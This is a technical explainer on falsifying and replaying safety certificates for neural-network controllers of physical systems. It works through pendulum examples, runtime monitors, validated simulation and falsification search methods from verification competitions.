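# Falsification and simulation replay as checks on certified neural controllers

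## What does a certificate for a neural controller claim, and what can a single run say about it?

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. Many times a second, it takes in measurements, such as an angle and a speed, and outputs a command, such as a motor torque. Engineers train these networks for robots, vehicles and power grids, where the control law is often too complicated to write by hand. Good behaviour in tests doesn't show what the network will do in untested states. A certificate is meant to close that gap. It is a mathematical function or set that satisfies certain conditions, and a theorem proves that those conditions guarantee a property, for instance that the system never enters a dangerous state. Software called a verifier checks whether the conditions hold.

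Verifiers have bugs, and every proof is about a model of the machine, not the machine itself. So engineers also check certified controllers by looking through simulations or logs of real operation for a run that contradicts the guarantee. Deliberately searching for such a run is called falsification, and comparing the certificate with the states of a simulated or recorded run is called replay. How much either check can show depends on exactly what the certificate guarantees.

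### A pendulum and its controller

A yearly competition for verification tools supplies a convenient example. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a ball of mass 0.5 on a weightless rod of length 0.5, balanced above its pivot, with a motor that can twist the rod. The state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. With the benchmark's values (no friction, gravity set to 1), the torque T moves the pendulum like this:

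dθ/dt = ω
dω/dt = 2 sin θ + 8T

These equations define the plant. The network reads θ and ω every 0.05 seconds, and the motor holds the resulting torque constant until the next reading, which is called sample-and-hold. The plant and controller, each taking the other's output as its input, form the closed loop. The network is fixed after training, so the starting state determines all later torques and states.

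That changes when something outside pushes the pendulum. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose and the engineer knows only within stated bounds. The benchmark pendulum has none, but a car model in the same competition adds an unknown error of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration. Each possible sequence of errors then gives its own trajectory, even from a single starting state.

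The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright (roughly 57 to 67 degrees), with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 seconds to 1 second, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The requirement applies to every starting state in those ranges and every instant in that half second. It doesn't cover what happens at 1.1 seconds, or from a start at 1.2 radians.

### Three kinds of certificate

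Checking such a requirement directly would mean solving the equations for every starting state and every disturbance. Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid this by replacing the requirement on trajectories with conditions on states.

A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy. It must be zero at the target state (here, upright and motionless), positive everywhere else, and falling along every trajectory. The last condition can be checked at any single state without a simulation, because the rate of change dV/dt is the slope of V multiplied by the velocity that the closed loop gives the state. If V never rises, a trajectory that starts where V ≤ ρ can never reach a state where V exceeds ρ. If V also keeps falling, the pendulum ends up at the target.

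The set V ≤ ρ must lie inside the region that the verifier checked, or the verifier must separately rule out escape through that region's edge. Otherwise a trajectory could leave the region while V was still falling and enter states where the conditions were not checked. The set that meets this requirement is the certified region, and the guarantee covers all future time for every trajectory that starts inside it.

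Disturbances weaken the guarantee. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a version for systems that move in discrete steps. For every state x in the region and every admissible disturbance w, the next state must stay inside the checked box and satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and ψ(w), the amount the disturbance may add, never exceeds a bound ν. If ν ≤ κρ, then from any state with V ≤ ρ the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, and the state remains in the region. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, each step removes at least a tenth of V and the disturbance can put back at most 0.1. The pendulum stays near upright for ever under any such pushing, but it need not come to rest.

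A barrier function B is a certificate of safety. It must be zero or negative on the set of initial states and positive on the set of unsafe states, and no trajectory may cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. One way to prevent crossing is to require that B strictly decrease along trajectories wherever it equals zero. *Construction of Parametric Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems using Interval Analysis* (2015) describes this condition as requiring the dynamics to push the state back at the border under any disturbance. A stricter alternative is to require that B never increase along trajectories anywhere. Either way, the claim covers all initial states, all admissible disturbances and unlimited time. Some researchers flip the sign and make B positive on the safe side, so replaying someone else's certificate requires knowing which convention it uses.

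To build a reachable-set enclosure, a tool starts from the whole set of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in one step later, and repeats this from the new set. Computing the exact sets is infeasible for neural controllers, so the tool computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set up to some final time, the system is safe until then, but the certificate doesn't cover anything later. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the pendulum benchmark this way in about four seconds. An enclosure that does touch the unsafe set is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the system never visits. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark in the same competition, the simulations looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably and the tool returned "unknown" after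 95 seconds.

All of these are worst-case claims. Probabilistic barrier functions instead bound the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a finite time, so a single bad run does not contradict the bound. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) train such functions in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*.

### How a certificate gets made, and where a false one can slip in

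A good V for a neural controller is hard to guess, so researchers usually train V as a second network. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train the controller and V together in a loop between two programs. The first, the learner, draws sample states, adds up a penalty wherever V is negative or rising, and adjusts both functions to reduce the total. A penalty of zero covers only the sampled states, so the second program, the verifier, searches for any state outside a tiny ball around the target where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. If it finds such a counterexample, the state is added to the training set and the learner runs again. If it proves that none exists, the loop ends and the proposed V becomes a certificate for the controller. Fossil 2.0, a tool by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), also splits the work between a learner and a verifier. In one of its worked examples, the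 learner trains on 1,000 sampled states and the verifier then checks the whole continuous domain.

A finite computation can cover infinitely many states by checking whole boxes of them at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues apply to control problems, takes an expression that must be positive throughout a region and constructs a linear function that lies below it on a given box. The linear function takes its lowest value at a corner of the box. If that value is positive, the expression is positive throughout the box. If not, the program splits the box and repeats the check on each half. It reports "verified" once no boxes remain, "falsified" if it finds a violating state, and "unknown" if time runs out.

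A bug in the verifier's code can produce a false "verified". If the routine that builds the linear function uses the wrong sign for one type of network layer, the function no longer lies below the expression, and the verifier passes boxes it should have split. Real verifiers have had bugs with this effect.

Arithmetic can also introduce errors, because the theorems concern exact real numbers and computers round. Near the target, both V and dV/dt shrink towards zero and rounding can decide the sign, which is one reason Chang and colleagues exclude the tiny ball around it. Li and colleagues' sample code requires an expression to stay below one millionth, where the textbook condition would use zero. These openly stated adjustments make the accepted statement slightly weaker than the theorem it resembles, but they are less worrying than rounding that nobody has accounted for.

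A valid proof can also rest on a wrong model. One of the competition tools, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, without the 0.05-second hold, so any guarantee it gives applies to a slightly different closed loop. The specification can also omit a safety requirement. Chang and colleagues warn that the Lyapunov conditions do not by themselves ensure safety, since a system may swing far out before it returns, so a pendulum with a valid certificate could still hit someone standing next to it.

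Errors in the verifier are more dangerous in the training loop than in a one-off check. The loop stops at the first proposal the verifier accepts, so if the verifier wrongly accepts some proposals, each round of training is another chance to produce one of them.

### Refuting and proving

A safety guarantee means that for every initial state, every admissible disturbance and every time, the system is outside the unsafe set. A single run can disprove it by showing one initial state, one disturbance and one moment at which the system is inside that set. For example, if the pendulum starts at θ = 1.1 and ω = 0.1 and its angle is 1.02 after 0.6 seconds, the requirement is false, regardless of how many other runs satisfy it. *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) makes the same point by stating that a safety problem with a barrier certificate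 has no counterexample.

Clean runs cannot prove that a certificate holds, because even a thousand of them, each from a different starting state, leave infinitely many starting states in the rectangle untested. Prajna (2005), who set out the theory of barrier certificates in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, concluded that verification by simulation is never exact, because nobody can test all the behaviours of such a system.

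Samples can amount to a proof if we assume a limit on how quickly things change between them. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work out how many samples this takes. If a grid needs 100 points along each direction, covering a system with six state variables takes 100⁶ points, or a trillion, while covering one trajectory takes about 100. A run is easy to check, but proves little, because it covers only one path through a very large space.

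The refuting run must be genuine. Ordinary simulators approximate the equations, so an angle of 1.0001 in the output may be an artefact. CORA's developers first simulate random runs. When one breaks the requirement, they recompute it with guaranteed enclosures because, they write, "simulations are not sound".

A finite run, even a genuine one, can't refute the stability claim that the pendulum eventually settles, because the pendulum might settle after the run ends. But the run can refute the certificate if it passes through a state where V is rising.

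### A false certificate for a safe system

Refuting a certificate is therefore different from showing that the system misbehaves. There are three separate claims: that the system is safe, that this particular certificate satisfies its conditions, and that the verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. A valid certificate implies that the system is safe, but the system can easily be safe even if the certificate is invalid.

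Take the same pendulum and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the network acts continuously and outputs exactly T = −(2 sin θ + θ + ω)/8. Gravity cancels, and the closed loop becomes dω/dt = −θ − ω. Let the initial states be those with θ² + ω² ≤ 1, and call the pendulum unsafe when θ is 2.5 or more in either direction. A learner proposes the barrier function

B = θ² + 4ω² − 4.

B is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 2.25 on the unsafe states, so the sign conditions hold. Its rate of change is −6θω − 8ω². At θ = 1.6 and ω = −0.6, B is zero and its rate of change is +2.88. This violates the condition that B must not rise at the border, so the certificate is false.

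The pendulum is still safe. The quantity θ² + ω² changes at the rate −2ω², which is never positive, so a run that starts with it at or below 1 keeps it there, and |θ| never exceeds 1, well short of 2.5. The violating state has θ² + ω² = 2.92, so no run from the initial set reaches it. Changing the coefficient of ω² from 4 to 1 gives a barrier function that never increases along any run, which makes the proof correct.

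A better certificate exists in this example for a general reason. Prajna proved that, under certain technical conditions, every safe system has some barrier certificate, and *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (2024) extends this equivalence between safety and the existence of a certificate to a class of systems with disturbances over finite time. An engineer whose certificate is refuted has reason to look for another one, since the refutation is not evidence that the controller needs replacing.

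Trained networks show the same gap between certificate and system. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 16-layer barrier function for a satellite approaching another satellite, which a conventional verifier had rejected in six seconds. They followed 323 simulated runs with a monitor, a program that checks the certificate in the region the satellite could reach within a set time. The monitor found a violated condition near only 5 of the runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and near 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The certificate was false in both cases, but most runs stayed away from the places where it failed. They note that even an incorrect certificate may be enough to ensure safety over limited parts of the state space.

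If the verifier had accepted B = θ² + 4ω² − 4, the single state (1.6, −0.6) would prove the verifier unsound, even if the pendulum never entered the unsafe set. A genuine run from the initial set into the unsafe set would refute all three claims, provided that the run used the same system the verifier was given.

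## How is a certificate replayed against a trajectory, and when is a mismatch real?

The state (1.6, −0.6) that refutes the pendulum's barrier function was easy to find because B has a short formula. When B is a trained network, engineers have to search for such states, and the easiest to try are those a run has already passed through. To replay a certificate, a program needs the times and states of the run, any recorded torques and disturbances, and the certificate conditions in the exact form the verifier accepted. It can then check the run against the requirement, the certificate conditions or the reachable-set enclosure.

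### Three checks on the same run

The requirement check doesn't use the certificate. For the benchmark pendulum, it only has to test the angle at each state in the half second that the requirement covers. If a run violates the requirement, the safety claim is false, whether the cause is a verifier bug, a wrong plant model or a mistyped bound. The check can't detect even a badly flawed certificate when the run meets the requirement.

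The condition check evaluates the certificate at each visited state. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, built a monitor called CertPM that does this alongside the requirement check. Their barrier condition is a practical one to replay. The rule that B must fall wherever B = 0 is almost useless on a run, because sampled states hardly ever have B exactly equal to zero. Yu and colleagues' condition applies at every state on the safe side. With the sign used for the pendulum, where B ≤ 0 is safe, it becomes

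dB/dt ≤ −B wherever B ≤ 0,

so B may climb towards zero, but no faster than the distance it still has to go. A replay program based on their monitor is short:

```
replay(B, times t[0..N], states x[0..N], margin e)
  for n = 0 to N:
    if x[n] is an initial state and B(x[n]) > 0:
        report "initial condition fails at step n"
    if x[n] is an unsafe state and B(x[n]) <= 0:
        report "unsafe-set condition fails at step n"
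    if n < N and B(x[n]) <= 0:
        rate = (B(x[n+1]) - B(x[n])) / (t[n+1] - t[n])
        if rate + B(x[n]) > e:
            report "rate condition fails near step n"
    if B(x[0]) <= 0 and B(x[n]) > 0:
        report "B crossed zero before step n"
```

The margin e allows for numerical and measurement error. The last test follows from the certificate conditions but is not itself one of them. A valid B that starts at or below zero stays there, so a positive value later proves that some condition failed along the trajectory, perhaps between two samples.

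Whether replay exposes a false certificate depends on which condition the program checks. For example, on a run of the same pendulum from θ = 1, ω = 0, the false barrier function B = θ² + 4ω² − 4 starts at −3 and rises at once, because the pendulum picks up speed. If the verifier accepted the strict condition that B never rises anywhere, the second sample refutes the certificate. If it accepted dB/dt ≤ −B, the certificate is still false, but no run from the initial set will refute it, because dB/dt + B stays below −1.5 on all of them.

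When a certificate is poor, the condition check can find far more violations than the requirement check. Yu and colleagues tried CertPM on a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Its controller and barrier function came from a published training method, and nobody had verified them. The drone was outside the unsafe set 93.99% of the time, but the rate condition held only 45.38% of the time. On a ship benchmark, the controller was almost always safe, but its barrier function did much worse. Retraining the drone's networks on states that failed the requirement check raised the share of time it was safe to 96.61%, and retraining on states that failed either check raised it to 99.13%. These failures came from learning, but a false certificate that a faulty verifier had accepted would show up on a run in the same way.

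The enclosure check applies when the certificate is a sequence of computed sets. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines it for physical machines. For each test, the check computes the reachable set from the recorded input and starting state, and requires the measured output to lie inside that set at every moment. A state outside its set refutes the enclosure even if the system is far from any unsafe state. A run can therefore expose a reachability tool that omits an error term and so computes sets slightly too small.

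The program has to compare each run with the right set. JuliaReach, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, split the pendulum's rectangle of starting states into 12 boxes and computed an enclosure for each. A run must stay inside the enclosure of the box it started from. If the program checked the run against all 12 enclosures together, it could miss a run that left its own enclosure but was still inside another.

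The enclosure check tests each time step separately, so a record can pass even if the model can't produce it. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives an example with a pendulum at rest. The only uncertainty is a single disturbance that shifts the angle by either +a or −a, and the angle then stays constant. The enclosure at both of the next two steps is the pair {−a, +a}. A record of +a followed by −a passes at both steps, but the model can't produce it because the two readings require opposite disturbances. A stricter test catches this by looking for one choice of disturbances that reproduces the whole record.

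### Simulated runs and logs

Whoever sets up a simulation knows the starting state, the disturbances and the equations. If the simulator uses the verifier's equations and the run violates a certificate condition, either the certificate is wrong or numerical error caused the violation.

A replay can disagree with a proof even when both use the same equations. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, fitted a barrier function to MATLAB simulations of a car that follows a path under neural control, then used the solver dReal to prove the barrier conditions. They warn that MATLAB and dReal may interpret the exponential function and the network's weights slightly differently. They get round this by using the simulations only to suggest candidates, and by assuming that the deployed car computes exactly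 what dReal analysed. dReal also has to prove that the function falls faster than one millionth per unit of time, so a smaller discrepancy in the rate can't turn a proved fall into a rise. Anyone who replayed the finished certificate in MATLAB and found a tiny violation would still have to work out which program was responsible.

A log from a real machine includes the effects of friction, delays and gusts that the equations omit, but it holds sensor readings, not states. If a pendulum has only an angle sensor, for example, the log's value for ω is an estimate that another program computed from successive angles. Lützow and colleagues point out that the true starting state and inputs of a real system are often unknown. If a gust pushed the machine, the log probably contains its effect but no measurement of the gust itself. Engineers therefore use the estimated state and the commanded input,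 and set the disturbances to their expected values.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, build monitors that test whether the model has at least one run leading from one reading to the next, allowing for sensor error and actuator disturbance within stated bounds. A mismatch is real when no such run exists. If a quantity x grows at the rate x² + x, for example, the model allows a reading of 2 to be followed by 3 but not by 1, because x can only grow from 2.

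The same rule applies to enclosures. Suppose the enclosure at 0.6 seconds puts the pendulum's angle between 0.80 and 0.95, and the sensor is accurate to 0.01. A reading of 0.955 is not a mismatch, since the true angle may be 0.945. A reading of 0.97 is a mismatch, since the true angle must be at least 0.96, but the error may be in the plant model rather than the enclosure computation. Readings inside the enclosure are much less conclusive. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that a real system's reachable set isn't available to compute with, so measurements have to be used instead, and a finite number of them leaves most of the set unsampled.

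A log also fixes the actions that the old controller took. If engineers retrain the network, they can feed it the logged states and read off the torques it would have chosen, but the first different torque would have led to a different next state, so the rest of the log describes a run that wouldn't have happened. Yu and colleagues therefore measured their repaired drone controller on 50 new runs. Old logs can still be used to replay a new certificate for an unchanged controller. With a plant model, they can also supply realistic test points for a changed one. At each logged state, the program computes the new torque, then the velocity that the model gives, and then the rate of change of V or B. This checks the conditions at those states but doesn't show whether the new controller would ever visit them.

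### False alarms and missed violations

Integration error in a simulator can make a valid certificate look false. The pendulum's corrected barrier function, B = θ² + ω² − 4, never rises as the pendulum moves. But it can rise in a simulation that uses forward Euler, which holds the current rates of change of θ and ω constant for the whole step. From θ = 1 and ω = 0, a step of 0.05 seconds leads to θ = 1 and ω = −0.05. This raises θ² + ω² from 1 to 1.0025, so B rises by 0.0025.

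Sasaki and colleagues use this same Euler step to define discrete-time versions of the competition's benchmarks. In a discrete-time version of this pendulum, the rise would be real and would refute a certificate for the discrete system, but not one for the continuous system.

Replay programs that lack the plant's equations have to estimate dV/dt from differences, as the pseudocode does, which can also introduce errors. Suppose a certificate requires V to fall at a rate of at least V, and the system meets this requirement exactly, so that V = e^(−t). Sampled every 0.1 seconds, V drops from 1 to 0.9048, which is a rate of −0.952. The condition requires −1 or lower, so the replay reports a false violation. The error is at most half the sampling interval times the fastest rate at which dV/dt can change, which is 0.05 here. Yu and colleagues give a general bound of this type, computed from limits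 on the certificate and the plant's equations. Setting the margin e to that bound removes the false alarm.

Conditions that only forbid B from rising are easier to check. If the states are exact and B is higher at one sample than at the previous one, B must have risen somewhere between them, so the violation is real even though its exact location is unknown.

Shorter sampling intervals reduce this error but increase the effect of sensor noise on the computed rate. An error of 0.001 in each angle reading near θ = 1 can change the difference between two values of θ² by 0.004. Dividing that by an interval of 0.05 seconds gives an error of 0.08 in the rate. With readings every millisecond, the error is 4, which would be too large to check any condition on this pendulum.

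For a probabilistic barrier function B, a single rise isn't a violation, because the condition limits only the average change. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore use a monitor that places bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and at each step bets part of it that B will rise. The stake grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. If the certificate is valid, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however long the run lasts.

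Tests of the monitor used 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. On two systems with valid certificates, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. On a system whose learned barrier function was false (a solver had found a definite counterexample), the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states. One false alarm came from a brief fluctuation, after which the stake soon collapsed. Requiring a larger stake early in the run prevented this false alarm but also delayed the alarms for false certificates. In tests on a robot arm with injected faults, some runs left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

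Sampling can also hide real violations. Cao and colleagues mention trajectories that cross a boundary and return before the next observation. A bound on speed limits how far a trajectory can stray between observations. If the pendulum's angular velocity never exceeds 0.4 in magnitude and readings come every 0.05 seconds, the angle can rise by at most 0.01 between two equal readings. A run whose readings never exceed 0.99 therefore never passed 1. If the readings reach 0.995, the requirement check is inconclusive.

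### Recomputing a run with guaranteed sets

A tool can check whether a violation in a simulation is real by repeating the run with sets instead of points, which is called validated simulation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the usual two-stage method for each time step. The tool first finds a rough box guaranteed to contain the trajectory throughout the step. It then computes a much smaller set for the end of the step, using an ordinary integration formula plus a bound on that formula's error over the rough box. When the network is in the loop, the tool also computes a set containing all the network's possible outputs.

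We can test this on the suspicious Euler step, which starts at θ = 1, ω = 0. We guess that for the next 0.05 seconds θ stays between 0.99 and 1, and ω between −0.06 and 0. Inside that box, θ changes at a rate between −0.06 and 0, and ω at a rate between −1 and −0.93. In 0.05 seconds, θ can therefore fall by at most 0.003 and ω by at most 0.05, so both stay inside the box, which proves the guess. The error of an Euler step depends on the second derivatives, which are also bounded on the box. Including this error puts θ at the end of the step between 0.99875 and 0.99884, and ω between −0.04877 and −0.04875, so θ² + ω² lies between 0.9998 and 1.0001. These bounds rule out the simulator's value of 1.0025, but they don't show whether θ² + ω² rose very slightly or fell. To determine that, the tool would need a shorter step or a more accurate formula.

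A violation is real if the whole set of possible states lies outside the permitted range at some moment, because the true state is somewhere in that set. If only part of the set lies outside, the run is inconclusive.

Two tools in the 2026 competition confirm violations in this way. CORA does it for simulated runs that break the requirement, while JuliaReach picks a starting point and runs the set-based computation from there. Both falsified a benchmark with a double pendulum, two links balanced end to end with a motor at each joint. Its two angles and two angular velocities all start between 1.0 and 1.3. The requirement for the controller named "more robust" is that all four stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, with a new network output every 0.02 seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest value of each variable, (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), and proved a violation within eighteen control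 periods, or 0.36 seconds. The computation took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for CORA. A third tool, CROWN-Reach, found its violation by plain simulation from the same point as JuliaReach, so JuliaReach's guaranteed sets support that result too.

The airplane benchmark has twelve state variables. The three velocities and three orientation angles each start between 0 and 1, and the other six variables start at zero. The sideways position and the three angles must stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds. JuliaReach again started from the highest values and proved that the sideways position leaves its range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. All three angles start exactly at their limit of 1 in this case, so a tiny numerical error in an ordinary simulation could push an angle past it. The proved violation is in the sideways position, which starts at zero, well within its range.

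An aircraft-collision benchmark from the same competition doesn't need this treatment, because its state moves in one-second steps by explicit formulas. This leaves no integration error, so rounding is the only source of numerical error. CROWN-Reach falsified the benchmark's failing cases by random simulation.

Validated simulation shares code with the verifier, which is a weakness. CORA recomputes a suspicious run with the same kind of reachability analysis that it uses for its proofs, so a bug in that analysis could affect both. This is unlikely to matter for the double pendulum and the airplane, since CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach all returned the same verdict. Validated simulation also can't turn a log into a guaranteed run, because it needs a known starting state and known bounds on every disturbance.

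### Verifying the certificate ahead of the system

The checks so far examine states after the system has visited them. That may be too late for a machine in operation because, as Mitsch and Platzer remark, a physical system, unlike a program, cannot go back and try another action. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate on a region ahead of the current state.

This takes little computation because a path needs far fewer grid points than the whole state space. The saving depends on how fast the conditions can change. If the quantity in a certificate condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the condition holds with a margin of c at some point, then it holds everywhere within a distance of c/L. Covering a line of length 1 then takes about L/c points, while covering a cube with side 1 in d dimensions takes about (L/c)^d. A run ten times as long needs ten times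 as many points, which is still far fewer than the cube needs. However, this estimate assumes that the path is known, and a system's future path is not. The monitor therefore has to check a region around the path, and the region widens the further ahead it checks.

The monitor has two parts. The first uses the states observed so far to compute a region that is certain to contain the system for a given time. The second, a verifier, decides whether the certificate conditions hold throughout that region. Henzinger and colleagues call the monitor sound if a positive verdict at time t guarantees that the conditions hold along the whole run up to time t + h, where h is the time the system needs to react, for instance to brake.

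Soundness depends on timing, because the system keeps moving while the verifier runs. If observations arrive every ε seconds, each check must finish in less than ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + h seconds. One ε allows for the computation and the other for the wait until the next verdict is ready. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a braking time of h = 1 second, each check has to cover 1.2 seconds. Once the monitor finds a violation, its verdict stays negative for the rest of the run.

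Their implementation handles a barrier function B made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into pieces, and B is linear on each piece, so the certificate conditions become a small set of linear inequalities. The monitor needs only limits on the commands the controller can give, not the controller's network. From these limits it builds a widening cone of possible future states. If the cone stays clear of the unsafe set, the monitor does nothing more at that step. If the cone touches the unsafe set, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a piece containing a point where B = 0, checks the conditions on it, and works outwards through neighbouring pieces inside the cone. If the conditions fail on any piece, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

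The test case was the satellite approach described earlier, which has six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. SEEV, a conventional verifier, proved two small barrier functions correct in 50 and 253 seconds, but ran for two hours without an answer on a third, which had 8 layers of 16 units. The monitor raised no warning on any of the 323 runs with the two correct functions. With the 8-layer function, the monitor found violations near 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and near 164 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. (The published counts for this network don't quite add up to 323 at the longer horizons, so the 164 may be slightly off.) The monitor thus refuted a certificate that SEEV's exhaustive search hadn't decided in two hours, even though it checked only the neighbourhood of each run.

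For every network, monitoring took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the control interval. But the soundness theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish. Checks are hardest near the border of the certified region, where the monitor may have to check many pieces and the fail-safe has the least time to act.

A warning from this monitor means that the conditions fail somewhere in the cone, possibly at a state the run never visits, whereas replay finds mismatches only at visited states. The monitor also relies on a verifier of its own, which replay doesn't need to evaluate B at a visited state. It is therefore an independent check only if its verifier doesn't share the bugs of the one that accepted the certificate.

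## How does a falsifier search for a violation?

A falsifier chooses its own test cases, using the result of each to choose the next, whereas replay tests runs an engineer already has. The kind of violation it searches for depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the pendulum stays below 1 radian, the falsifier must find a trajectory that reaches 1 radian. Refuting a barrier function takes only a single state, plus a disturbance if the plant has one, at which a certificate condition fails.

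Searching for a trajectory takes a lot of computation because each attempt requires a full simulation, and the falsifier has to choose a starting state and an input for every moment of the run. Searching for a state requires no simulation. The program only evaluates the certificate condition, and for the pendulum it has just two numbers to choose. But the state it finds, like (1.6, −0.6) earlier, may be one the system never reaches.

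### Scoring a run

A falsifier computes a robustness value for each run and searches for trajectories that lower it. This value measures how far the run is from violating the requirement. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it. A pass-or-fail verdict would give the search little guidance, because most early runs pass.

Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about when a quantity must stay within limits. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules for scoring such a statement. The score of a comparison such as θ ≤ 1 is its margin, 1 − θ. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always" takes the smallest score in the time interval, and "at some time" takes the largest.

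Suppose a simulation of the benchmark pendulum gives these angles:

| Time (s) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds on, so the earlier reading of 1.02 doesn't count. The robustness value is the smallest margin from then on, which is 0.04, at 0.5 seconds. If the requirement also said that the angle must fall below 0.9 at some time, that part would score 0.03, from the reading of 0.87, and the whole requirement would score 0.03, the lower of the two scores.

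Under these rules, the score can stay the same even when the search gets closer to a violation. One requirement for a car model in the competition's falsification category says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A run violates this if the engine stays below 3,000 and the speed reaches 35 in those 4 seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 30. The engine is 400 away from what a violation requires and the speed is 5 away, and the score is the larger number, 400. If the next run changes only the speed, raising it to 34, the score is still 400. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem. Requirements about gears cause a different difficulty because gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5,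 when the input changes slightly.

### Reducing an input signal to a few numbers

The car model's inputs are the throttle and the brake. For a certified controller, the disturbance is the input, since the falsifier may pick any sequence within the stated bounds. Specifying the throttle and brake every 0.01 seconds for 50 seconds would take 10,000 numbers, which is far too many to search. Falsifiers instead choose the values at a few moments, called control points, and either hold each value constant until the next point or draw a smooth curve between them.

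Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so ten numbers describe a run. Their main example is requirement AT1, that the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With no braking and full throttle at only the first three control points, the speed reaches at most 119.6 in that time, which gives a robustness value of 0.4, and passes 120 shortly afterwards. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already easing off before the 20 seconds are up. Full throttle at all seven points gives a speed of 120.2 and a robustness value of −0.2, which is a violation.

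The choice of control points can matter more than the search method. The competition has a free input format, where each team picks its own control points and curves, and a fixed one, where the input is a series of constant steps. One requirement is that the car must not leave first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. In the free format, random search found a violation in one trial out of ten, after 923 simulations. In the fixed format, it found violations in all ten trials, after 21 simulations on average, probably because sudden steps in throttle and brake cause gear changes that smoother inputs don't.

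A search that finds no violation has covered, at most, the signals that its control points can produce. If a controller fails only when a gust lasts half a second, a falsifier that holds each wind speed for five seconds will never find the failure, no matter how many simulations it runs.

### Choosing the next run

Random search draws every control point at random and ignores the scores of earlier runs. It needs about 40 simulations on average to find a violation if one input in 40 breaks the requirement, but about a million if only one in a million does. Finding such rare violations is impractical without rare-event methods, which steer sampling towards unlikely failures.

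Most tools do use the scores. Simulated annealing changes the current input slightly and keeps the change if the score falls. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the score worse, which helps it move away from inputs that no small change would improve. ATheNA, a tool that works this way, mixes the robustness value with a score written by an engineer who has studied the model. For the first-gear requirement, the engineer's score rewards throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three control points, and the robustness value gets no weight. ATheNA's results therefore depend partly on the engineer's knowledge of the model.

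Evolutionary methods keep a population of inputs. CMA-ES, for example, draws a batch from a normal distribution, picks the inputs with the lowest scores, and moves and stretches the distribution towards them before drawing again.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried input and how uncertain that prediction is. It then simulates an input whose predicted score is low or very uncertain, and updates the model with the result. The tool Ψ-TaLiRo does this after 100 initial samples. (It can also run a method called Part-X, which puts confidence bounds on the share of inputs that fail.)

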